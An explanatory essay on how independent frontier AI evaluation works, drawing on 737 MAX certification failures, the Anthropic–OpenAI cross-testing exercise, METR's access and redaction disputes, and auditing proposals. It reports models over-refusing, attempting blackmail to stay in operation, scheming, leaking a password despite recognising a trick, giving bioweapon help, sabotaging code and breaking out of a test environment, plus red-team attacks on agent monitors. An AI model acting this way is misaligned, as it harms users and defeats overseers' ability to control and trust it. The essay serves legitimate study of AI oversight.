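Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first left 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had left Boeing 79 of 91.

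Official investigations describe several points at which information about MCAS did not reach the people who needed it. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as part of an older system. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed to this, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee.

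In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it also worked at low speeds and could move the plane's horizontal tail about four times as far. The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents explaining the change. A Boeing pilot also asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

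The House committee also found that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the agency. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

### What delegation explains

The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An international panel of aviation regulators also heard of such pressure, and concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

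Other failures had little to do with delegation. FAA officials decided for themselves how much training pilots needed, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that its pilots had misled them, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial. Boeing would also have had a strong commercial motive to avoid extra training whoever did the certification, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed time in a simulator.

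The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was effective overall.

The evidence that delegation kept bad news inside Boeing is therefore fairly good, but it is much harder to show that FAA engineers would have rejected the design if they had done all the work themselves.

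### What has changed since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It left delegation in place but changed the conditions:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it.
- Those employees may speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including ones that can move the plane's controls without a command from the pilot.
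- Before delegating decisions about a critical design feature, the FAA must itself check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

The act also created an expert panel, which reported in 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish people through pay and the order of layoffs, which weakens the legal right to speak up.

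Most news since then about Boeing's authority concerns a different task, certifying that each finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did it in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA gave the task back to Boeing for all planes of both types, saying that its inspectors and Boeing's had been making similar findings. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, called the decision a significant milestone for Boeing as it increases production.

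The alternating weeks were a sensible and rare test. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results, so their good record mainly shows that they can do the job well when checked. It is also weak evidence of whether Boeing's employees would speak up about a flaw in a new design, which was the problem with MCAS.

Government inspectors can also miss defects. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The plane was a few months old, and the FAA, not Boeing, had been issuing the final certificates for the MAX since 2019.

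### What carries over to AI

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a chimney emits the same amount of dust whoever measures it, and because the law sets a limit. Some AI test results can also be rechecked. If an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous answers to 12 questions out of 100, a second evaluator can put the same questions to the same version of the model and should get a similar number.

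An evaluator's judgement of whether a model is dangerous is harder to check. If one evaluator works for a week and finds no way to make a model help with a biological weapon, and a second works for a month and finds one, the first may have been protecting the developer or may just have had less time. In Gujarat the researchers could recognise cheating from hundreds of readings bunched just below a limit, but there are far too few frontier models for such a pattern to appear. Even if both evaluators found nothing, the model could still be dangerous.

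Aviation has firmer standards than AI. Under the FAA's rules, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures should be extremely rare, which engineers usually take to mean fewer than one per billion flight hours. But the analysis of MCAS still depended on a guess about how fast pilots would react. AI safety assessments rely on such guesses throughout, for example about how much a terrorist could already learn without the model. The company that employs or pays the tester is in a good position to influence these guesses. The rule that the FAA must check such assumptions itself could probably be applied to AI, because it does not require measuring the danger exactly.

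FAA officials also made decisions about a version of MCAS that Boeing had since made more powerful. Similarly, AI developers often keep training a model or connect it to new tools after outsiders have begun testing, so even an honest report can describe an outdated version.

Honest reports had an effect in Gujarat because the regulator could shut a factory down. Most AI developers can release a model whatever the tester finds, so making testers more independent might improve the reports without changing what the companies do.

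Most of this evidence concerns testers who are too lenient because they depend on the company they test. Rival developers don't have that dependence, but they may exaggerate the problems they find. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for matching the second reading, so in principle it discouraged exaggeration as well as concealment. But few of those auditors had much reason to exaggerate, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a bonus would restrain a competitor who did.

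## What have AI developers' tests of one another's models shown?

Frontier developers have formally tested each other's models only once. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results that August. This is the closest anyone has come to Musk's plan, but neither company could delay the other's launch.

### How the exercise worked

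OpenAI (2025) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, so it had nearly the same access as a paying customer. But each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models because they would have interfered with the tests.

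OpenAI mostly reused its existing tests, which checked whether a model follows its instructions when a user tries to override them, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards), makes up facts, or schemes against its users. Anthropic relied more on simulation. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, software agents built on Claude generated thousands of long conversations with the models. Another agent carried out 50 investigations of each model, of about 100 turns each. Anthropic also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone or leak documents.

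| Tester | What it tested | Result | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 | Neither |
| OpenAI | Keeping to instructions when a user objects | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and well ahead of the rest | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models behind o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Making up facts | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more | Both |
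| OpenAI | Scheming | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse | Both |
| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or the Claude models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Agreeing with users' delusions | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 | Both |
| Anthropic | Refusing reasonable requests in extreme cases | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 | OpenAI |

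The most serious result was that the three OpenAI models gave detailed help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Some safeguards were off during the tests, so an ordinary customer might have had less success. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own Claude models, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive.

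### Unfair tests

Both companies admitted that their tests did not treat all the models equally. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by looking for ways to make OpenAI's own models fail. Nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses in the same way, so Claude had an advantage. A company's tests can therefore favour either its own models or a competitor's, depending on whether the company has already fixed the faults that the tests look for.

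Anthropic's tests may have favoured its own models. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output. It also ran most of its tests in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's advice on using its API. This may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Automatic grading caused another problem. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised versions, and a program scored the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, which affected Claude more often. For example, when asked how a landlord could hide a dislike of babies, old people and disabled people from prospective tenants, Opus 4 gave lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the program marked this as a failure. But Claude did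 sometimes answer harmful questions if the user put them in the past tense.

That correction is the best evidence in the exercise that OpenAI did not exaggerate its competitor's faults. OpenAI could have published the raw scores, which made the competitor look worse, and few readers would have noticed. But checking answers by hand takes time, and a reviewer with two weeks before a launch could skip it and use the deadline as an excuse.

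### Was either company lenient?

Neither company seems to have been obviously lenient towards the other. Anthropic published the finding about biological weapons, and OpenAI published Claude's 70% refusal rate. Each also published results favourable to its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, meaning that o3 behaved more as its developer intended.

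The companies risked very little by being honest, though. In the earlier example of two incumbents, a company profited from reporting a flaw because the report delayed a launch. Here the models were already on sale and neither company could stop a release, so each had far less to gain from writing a harsh report and less to lose by receiving one. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 a few weeks before the results came out, so it could answer criticism of its older models by pointing to improvements in the new one. The companies still had some commercial interest in the results, which, according to VentureBeat, they thought would help businesses choose between models.

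Both companies had also volunteered, and a developer that expected a humiliating report would probably have declined. Each knew that the other was writing about its models at the same time. This may have made them careful or polite, and outsiders cannot tell which because they don't know what either company left out. Anthropic released its test materials, so other people can repeat some of the work and partly check what it reported, but this doesn't check anything Anthropic chose not to test.

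The exercise gives only modest support to Musk's main argument, that developers miss their own errors. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, though a company has an obvious reason to say it already knew. OpenAI also credited Anthropic with trying less conventional situations, including conversations about spirituality and scenarios that tempt a model to become a whistleblower. A second developer may help more by having different ideas about what to test than by being eager to find fault.

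### What has happened since

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a second round of testing each other's models, and there was no public report of any frontier developer letting a competitor test an unreleased model. The agreement the two companies discussed in early 2026 would have covered only models already on sale. It may still return in some form, since The Information reported that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others.

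Researchers connected to Anthropic have continued to test competitors' public models without a mutual arrangement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic and another at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and so did models from the same company.

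Like Google's Project Zero, these researchers examine products that are already public. They have less opportunity than Musk's reviewers would to agree with rivals not to report each other's flaws, but their findings come too late to stop a dangerous model from being released.

### Why developers guard unreleased models

A competitor with two weeks of pre-release access would learn what a new model can do, roughly when it will launch and where its safeguards fail. Even without copying any of the model's answers, it could respond by cutting prices or bringing forward its own launch. Ehsan points out that the harm to the developer would be immediate, while greater safety would benefit everyone else only a little. Reuters found that developers are wary even of outside evaluators, which don't compete with them, because they fear for their trade secrets.

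Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from going first, because a company that refuses outside testing has no written warnings for plaintiffs to find. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary. Requiring every company to take part would make the legal risk more equal, but the company with the best unreleased model would still have the most to lose from showing it.

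Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, increases the potential loss. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a joint advisory that September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI and listed xAI's model Grok among the targets. Musk considers Chinese participation indispensable, so he may well be proposing to give early access to some of the companies that the US government accuses of copying Grok.

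### What logs can and cannot reveal

Musk replies that distillation would be visible in the logs. A log can record who sent each prompt, when, and the model's output. In a formal review, the developer would know which accounts belonged to the tester, so a large number of questions unrelated to safety would stand out. Anonymous copying is harder to detect. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies spread their requests across several cloud providers and used resellers whose systems hide information about the customer.

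A log is much weaker evidence of why the tester wanted the answers. Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges for each fraudulent account, whereas OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test needed about 1,200 prompts for each model, so volume alone would not distinguish someone copying a model from a conscientious tester. Copying may not even require large volumes. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples from a Google model, and it then beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Their starting model was already strong, as any frontier developer's would be.

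Many developers hide part of a model's reasoning, the working that it produces before its final answer, because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities, but hiding it also weakens safety tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes how the company stopped an attempt to extract such reasoning that had begun by early July. Yet OpenAI had itself relied on Claude's reasoning in the 2025 exercise. In one test, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it and concluded that it should return an empty reply, but then printed the password in its answer. The answer alone would have shown the leak, but not that the model had understood the trick.

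Logs also cover only the developer's own systems. The tester would train its models on its own computers, so proving that it never trained on the answers would mean inspecting its training data, which is a trade secret too. No log can record what an engineer learned by watching the model work.

Auditing the logs can also hurt the tester, because a developer that reads them sees the tester's questions and can train its next model to pass them. This is the kind of tuning Musk wants to prevent. A neutral party could hold the logs instead, and the logs might then be more useful against lenient testing than against theft. The neutral party could see, for example, that a reviewer had reported no problems after sending only 40 prompts, which is too few for a thorough test. But 华尔街见闻 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's draft agreement included a promise to keep no data. If that promise covered prompts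 as well as answers, there would have been little left to audit.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

A developer can also cut off a rival's access to its models. In August 2025, a few weeks before the two companies published their joint exercise, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. It alleged that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI could still use its API for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice.

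Anthropic had a plausible commercial grievance, and OpenAI published its findings about Claude anyway, so the dispute does not show that Anthropic wanted to suppress criticism. The exception suggests that a developer can deny access to a competitor's programmers while still allowing its safety testers in. But Anthropic granted the exception at its own discretion, and the boundary between safety testing and competitive research is not obvious, since a test of how well Claude writes malicious code also measures how well it writes code. A less scrupulous developer could end an unwelcome safety test by calling it competitive research.

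Developers of open-weight models have no such defence. Once anyone can download a model, a competitor can test it indefinitely and publish whatever it likes. If rivals reviewed models after release, open-weight developers would therefore face more hostile testing than companies that keep their models on their own servers, unless a rule guaranteed access to both kinds of model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

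American developers already cooperate in a more limited way through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but they do not show one another unreleased models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Neither Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

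Sharing a warning is easier than judging a competitor. If one Forum member discovers a jailbreak that works on every member's models, all of them benefit from hearing about it, and none has to call another's product unsafe. OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared such cooperation to the way airlines help each other with safety, according to Claims Journal. The comparison fits the Forum better than it fits Musk's plan, because airlines do not review each other's new planes before those planes carry passengers.

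Some of the Forum's members also own parts of others. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in a single quarter, by Ehsan's account. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to report a flaw that would delay the competitor's launch. Under Musk's plan, Google would be one of the reviewers testing Anthropic's models.

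## How independent are the outside evaluators that AI developers use?

An outside evaluator has no competing model to sell, so it has less reason than Google or xAI to hold back another developer. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and the developer often has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

### Who the evaluators are

The most prominent outside evaluator is probably METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations, from sources including the Packard Foundation, employees of the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has not accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier developers' employees. It is still well funded. Donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

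It does need permission to see unreleased models, though, and developers also give it a lot of free use of their models. The terms have improved since 2025:

| METR's work | What it could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | The unreleased model, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and private information on how they used and monitored AI | METR, but each company approved any non-public facts about itself |
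| Work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the newest arrangement as "employee-like access". Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

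Some of METR's other visits have been short. In early 2026 one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In the autumn another employee did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities on both visits.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and with Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pays Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture also announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and to sell Claude-based services to Accenture's clients. Anthropic's own criteria state that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates.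 Accenture is too big to depend on one customer, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The Next Web has also reported, citing Reuters, that AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish (Stan, 2026).

Apollo Research is a British organisation that tests whether models scheme against their users. Its findings have mostly reached the public through developers' own reports. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic included that advice in its report on the model and released a later version. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but Anthropic decided whether to publish the advice.

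Epoch AI, a research non-profit, mostly tests models that are already public, so it needs nobody's permission. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics test, and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch had agreed not to reveal this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. Epoch later admitted that it should have insisted on being open with them. Nobody showed that the scores were wrong, but for about six weeks after the test's release, readers could not have known that OpenAI's involvement gave them a reason to question the scores.

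### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work in its offices and publish their main findings "without editorial control" from the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours. A few days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

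On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately been seeking significant control over publication. According to Stan, they wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, however, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand.

The companies said they feared that evaluators working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another. One of the people told Reuters about two possible precautions. Developers' employees could watch the evaluators at work, or evaluators embedded at one developer could agree not to work at another at the same time. Either might protect secrets, but both have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. An evaluator that can work for only one developer at a time depends on that developer more heavily, and has less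 chance to notice that the developer's safeguards are worse than everyone else's.

Both companies disputed parts of the story, according to Stan. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts. Anthropic therefore confirmed that it keeps a veto over some evaluators' reports, and the anonymous sources matter mainly as evidence of how much more control the companies wanted.

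Stan also describes a contract seen by Reuters. According to the contract, the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is right, some developers have given up more control than Anthropic did in its agreement with METR.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, although the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it by codename.

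Precautions against leaks leave open what an evaluator may publish. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies value most can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A METR report published three weeks later shows how large this overlap can be.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research is a commercial advantage but also a danger sign, because models could improve faster than anyone can test them. METR said it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering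 any non-public information, which is broader than the agreed categories in Anthropic's announcement.

METR has responded to this problem by insisting on being open about it. Its agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

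Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in September that the evidence matters more than the verdict. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that standards cannot develop in such a young science if people must rely on opaque judgement. METR's November report supports her point, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently cannot see it.

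### How a veto distorts the record

A developer that can veto the publication of test results can mislead the public even if every test is honest. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 tests and find a serious problem in 30. If developers block 15 of those 30 reports and none of the others, the public sees 85 reports, of which 15 describe a serious problem. The rate of serious problems then appears to be about 18% instead of 30%.

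Readers who knew that 100 tests had taken place could infer that developers were blocking bad reports, since every missing report would be a bad one. Trade secrets make that harder. Suppose developers also block 15 good reports because they contain real secrets. Then 30 reports are missing and half of them are bad, so a missing report is grounds for suspicion but proves nothing about any particular model. The public cannot be suspicious of a missing report if it never learns that the test took place.

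Researchers have measured selective publication in medicine. Drug companies had to register their antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so Erick Turner and colleagues could compare the full list with what medical journals had published. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), they counted 74 trials. Journals had published 37 of the 38 that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. Drug companies had more control over these trials than an AI developer has over METR, so the distortion in AI is probably smaller. Nobody can measure it, because no regulator holds a full list of AI evaluations.

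METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names four developers that took part, none of which could veto the report. But any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

A developer can also influence a report that it has no power to block. METR, which has been more candid about this than most evaluators, says that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected which redactions it fought. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This is normal editing, but METR says that its relationships were part of the reason. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although such comparisons are what a customer choosing between models most needs.

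Outside review can clarify a developer's public claims, even with heavy redactions. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but without METR few people would have learned how close to two the estimate was.

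### Friends, free access and effective altruism

Critics have also accused evaluators of being too close to the companies through ties that contracts don't cover. METR investigated July's break-out from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a fair answer about the investigation, but METR will have to decide who may work on OpenAI from now on. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

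People in the field respond that it has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to testing frontier models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR must hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on how they train their models. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, since a tester who hopes for a job at a developer may treat it leniently.

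Free use of models is probably a minor problem in itself, because METR could presumably pay for public models with some of its $71 million. But it could not buy access to unreleased ones. So far, METR has kept its access to Anthropic despite criticizing the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than ever. Other developers may be less tolerant, and a less famous evaluator with fewer donors would be easier to drop.

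Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could wipe out humanity. METR's donors include funds with roots in the movement and many without. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too closely tied to the top AI companies.

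Evaluators biased by their expectation of catastrophe would tend to exaggerate the danger, while those biased by friendships at the company would tend to play it down. METR has done neither consistently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A handful of reports can't rule out either bias, particularly because outsiders can't see the evidence behind them.

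A shared outlook could become capture if evaluators gave the benefit of the doubt to Anthropic, which has more ties to the movement than most of its competitors. Nobody has tested whether they do. It is more likely that evaluators with similar worries all look for the same dangers. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations don't measure how often models write insecure software or how much their answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so he has an interest too, but evaluators from different backgrounds would be less likely to all miss the same problems.

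### A proposal for real audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, describes how outside evaluation could become more like financial auditing. An auditor would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet accepted standards. The auditor would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released.

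The paper grades audits by how much an outsider has to take on trust, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper considers this the best of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. The leading developers should aim for this soon.
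- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, but the methods are not ready yet.
- At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. This is also out of reach for now.

METR's work inside Anthropic has moved towards AAL-2. The paper's reasoning implies that nobody should word an audit's conclusion more strongly than the audit's level supports. An AAL-1 audit can find no problem even if the company hid one.

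For the higher levels, auditors would need access to a model's internal workings and training process, to records of computing power and management decisions, and to staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that no outsider may see. The public might get a redacted report, while the full one would go to the developer's board and, in some cases, regulators. That would partly solve the problem with METR's November report, because somebody with authority over Anthropic could check whether the redactions hid anything alarming.

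A report's conclusions would also lapse automatically if the developer changed the model in a way that undermined the auditor's assumptions.

The rules on conflicts of interest address most of the complaints about today's evaluators. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and the paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Evidence from Gujarat's factories and from bond ratings suggests that the contracts and the method of payment matter a good deal. The waiting period is harder to judge, because it would reduce auditors' incentive to please a possible future employer but could also leave auditors in such a small field short of people who know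 how frontier models work.

Many of the authors would benefit if demand for auditing grew. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit he founded to promote such audits. Three of the others work at METR, two at Apollo Research and one at UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification. Their case for using private auditors, instead of relying entirely on governments, therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's case for testing itself. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and some of its rules would restrict the authors' own organisations.

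### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does not require outside assessments. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

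The law lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had to negotiate a similar right to describe redactions. The legal requirement covers only the developer's own documents, so it doesn't help an evaluator whose report the developer blocks.

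Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the law lets companies manage their own risks while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. They consider this a first step and argue that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also stress that early decisions, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape how California manages these risks for years.

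The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how hard it is to keep this field's experts separate from its companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, is now at OpenAI. Conrad Stosz, another of the report's writers, also co-wrote the auditing paper and works for Transluce, which evaluates AI models. The report discloses all these jobs, so readers can at least take them into account.

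Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

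## Would an industry-funded standards body be safer than review by rivals?

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and rival developers can profit from delaying each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a single testing body for the whole industry, which could avoid both problems. The body would employ its own testers, so no competitor could slant a verdict by itself, and no developer could pick a friendly tester. But most of its funding would come from the companies whose models it tested.

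### Hassabis's plan

The plan comes from Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis wants independent members to have a majority, and hoped in July that the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

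The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as a frontier model, whether it came from America or China and whether or not the public could download it. Models below it, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

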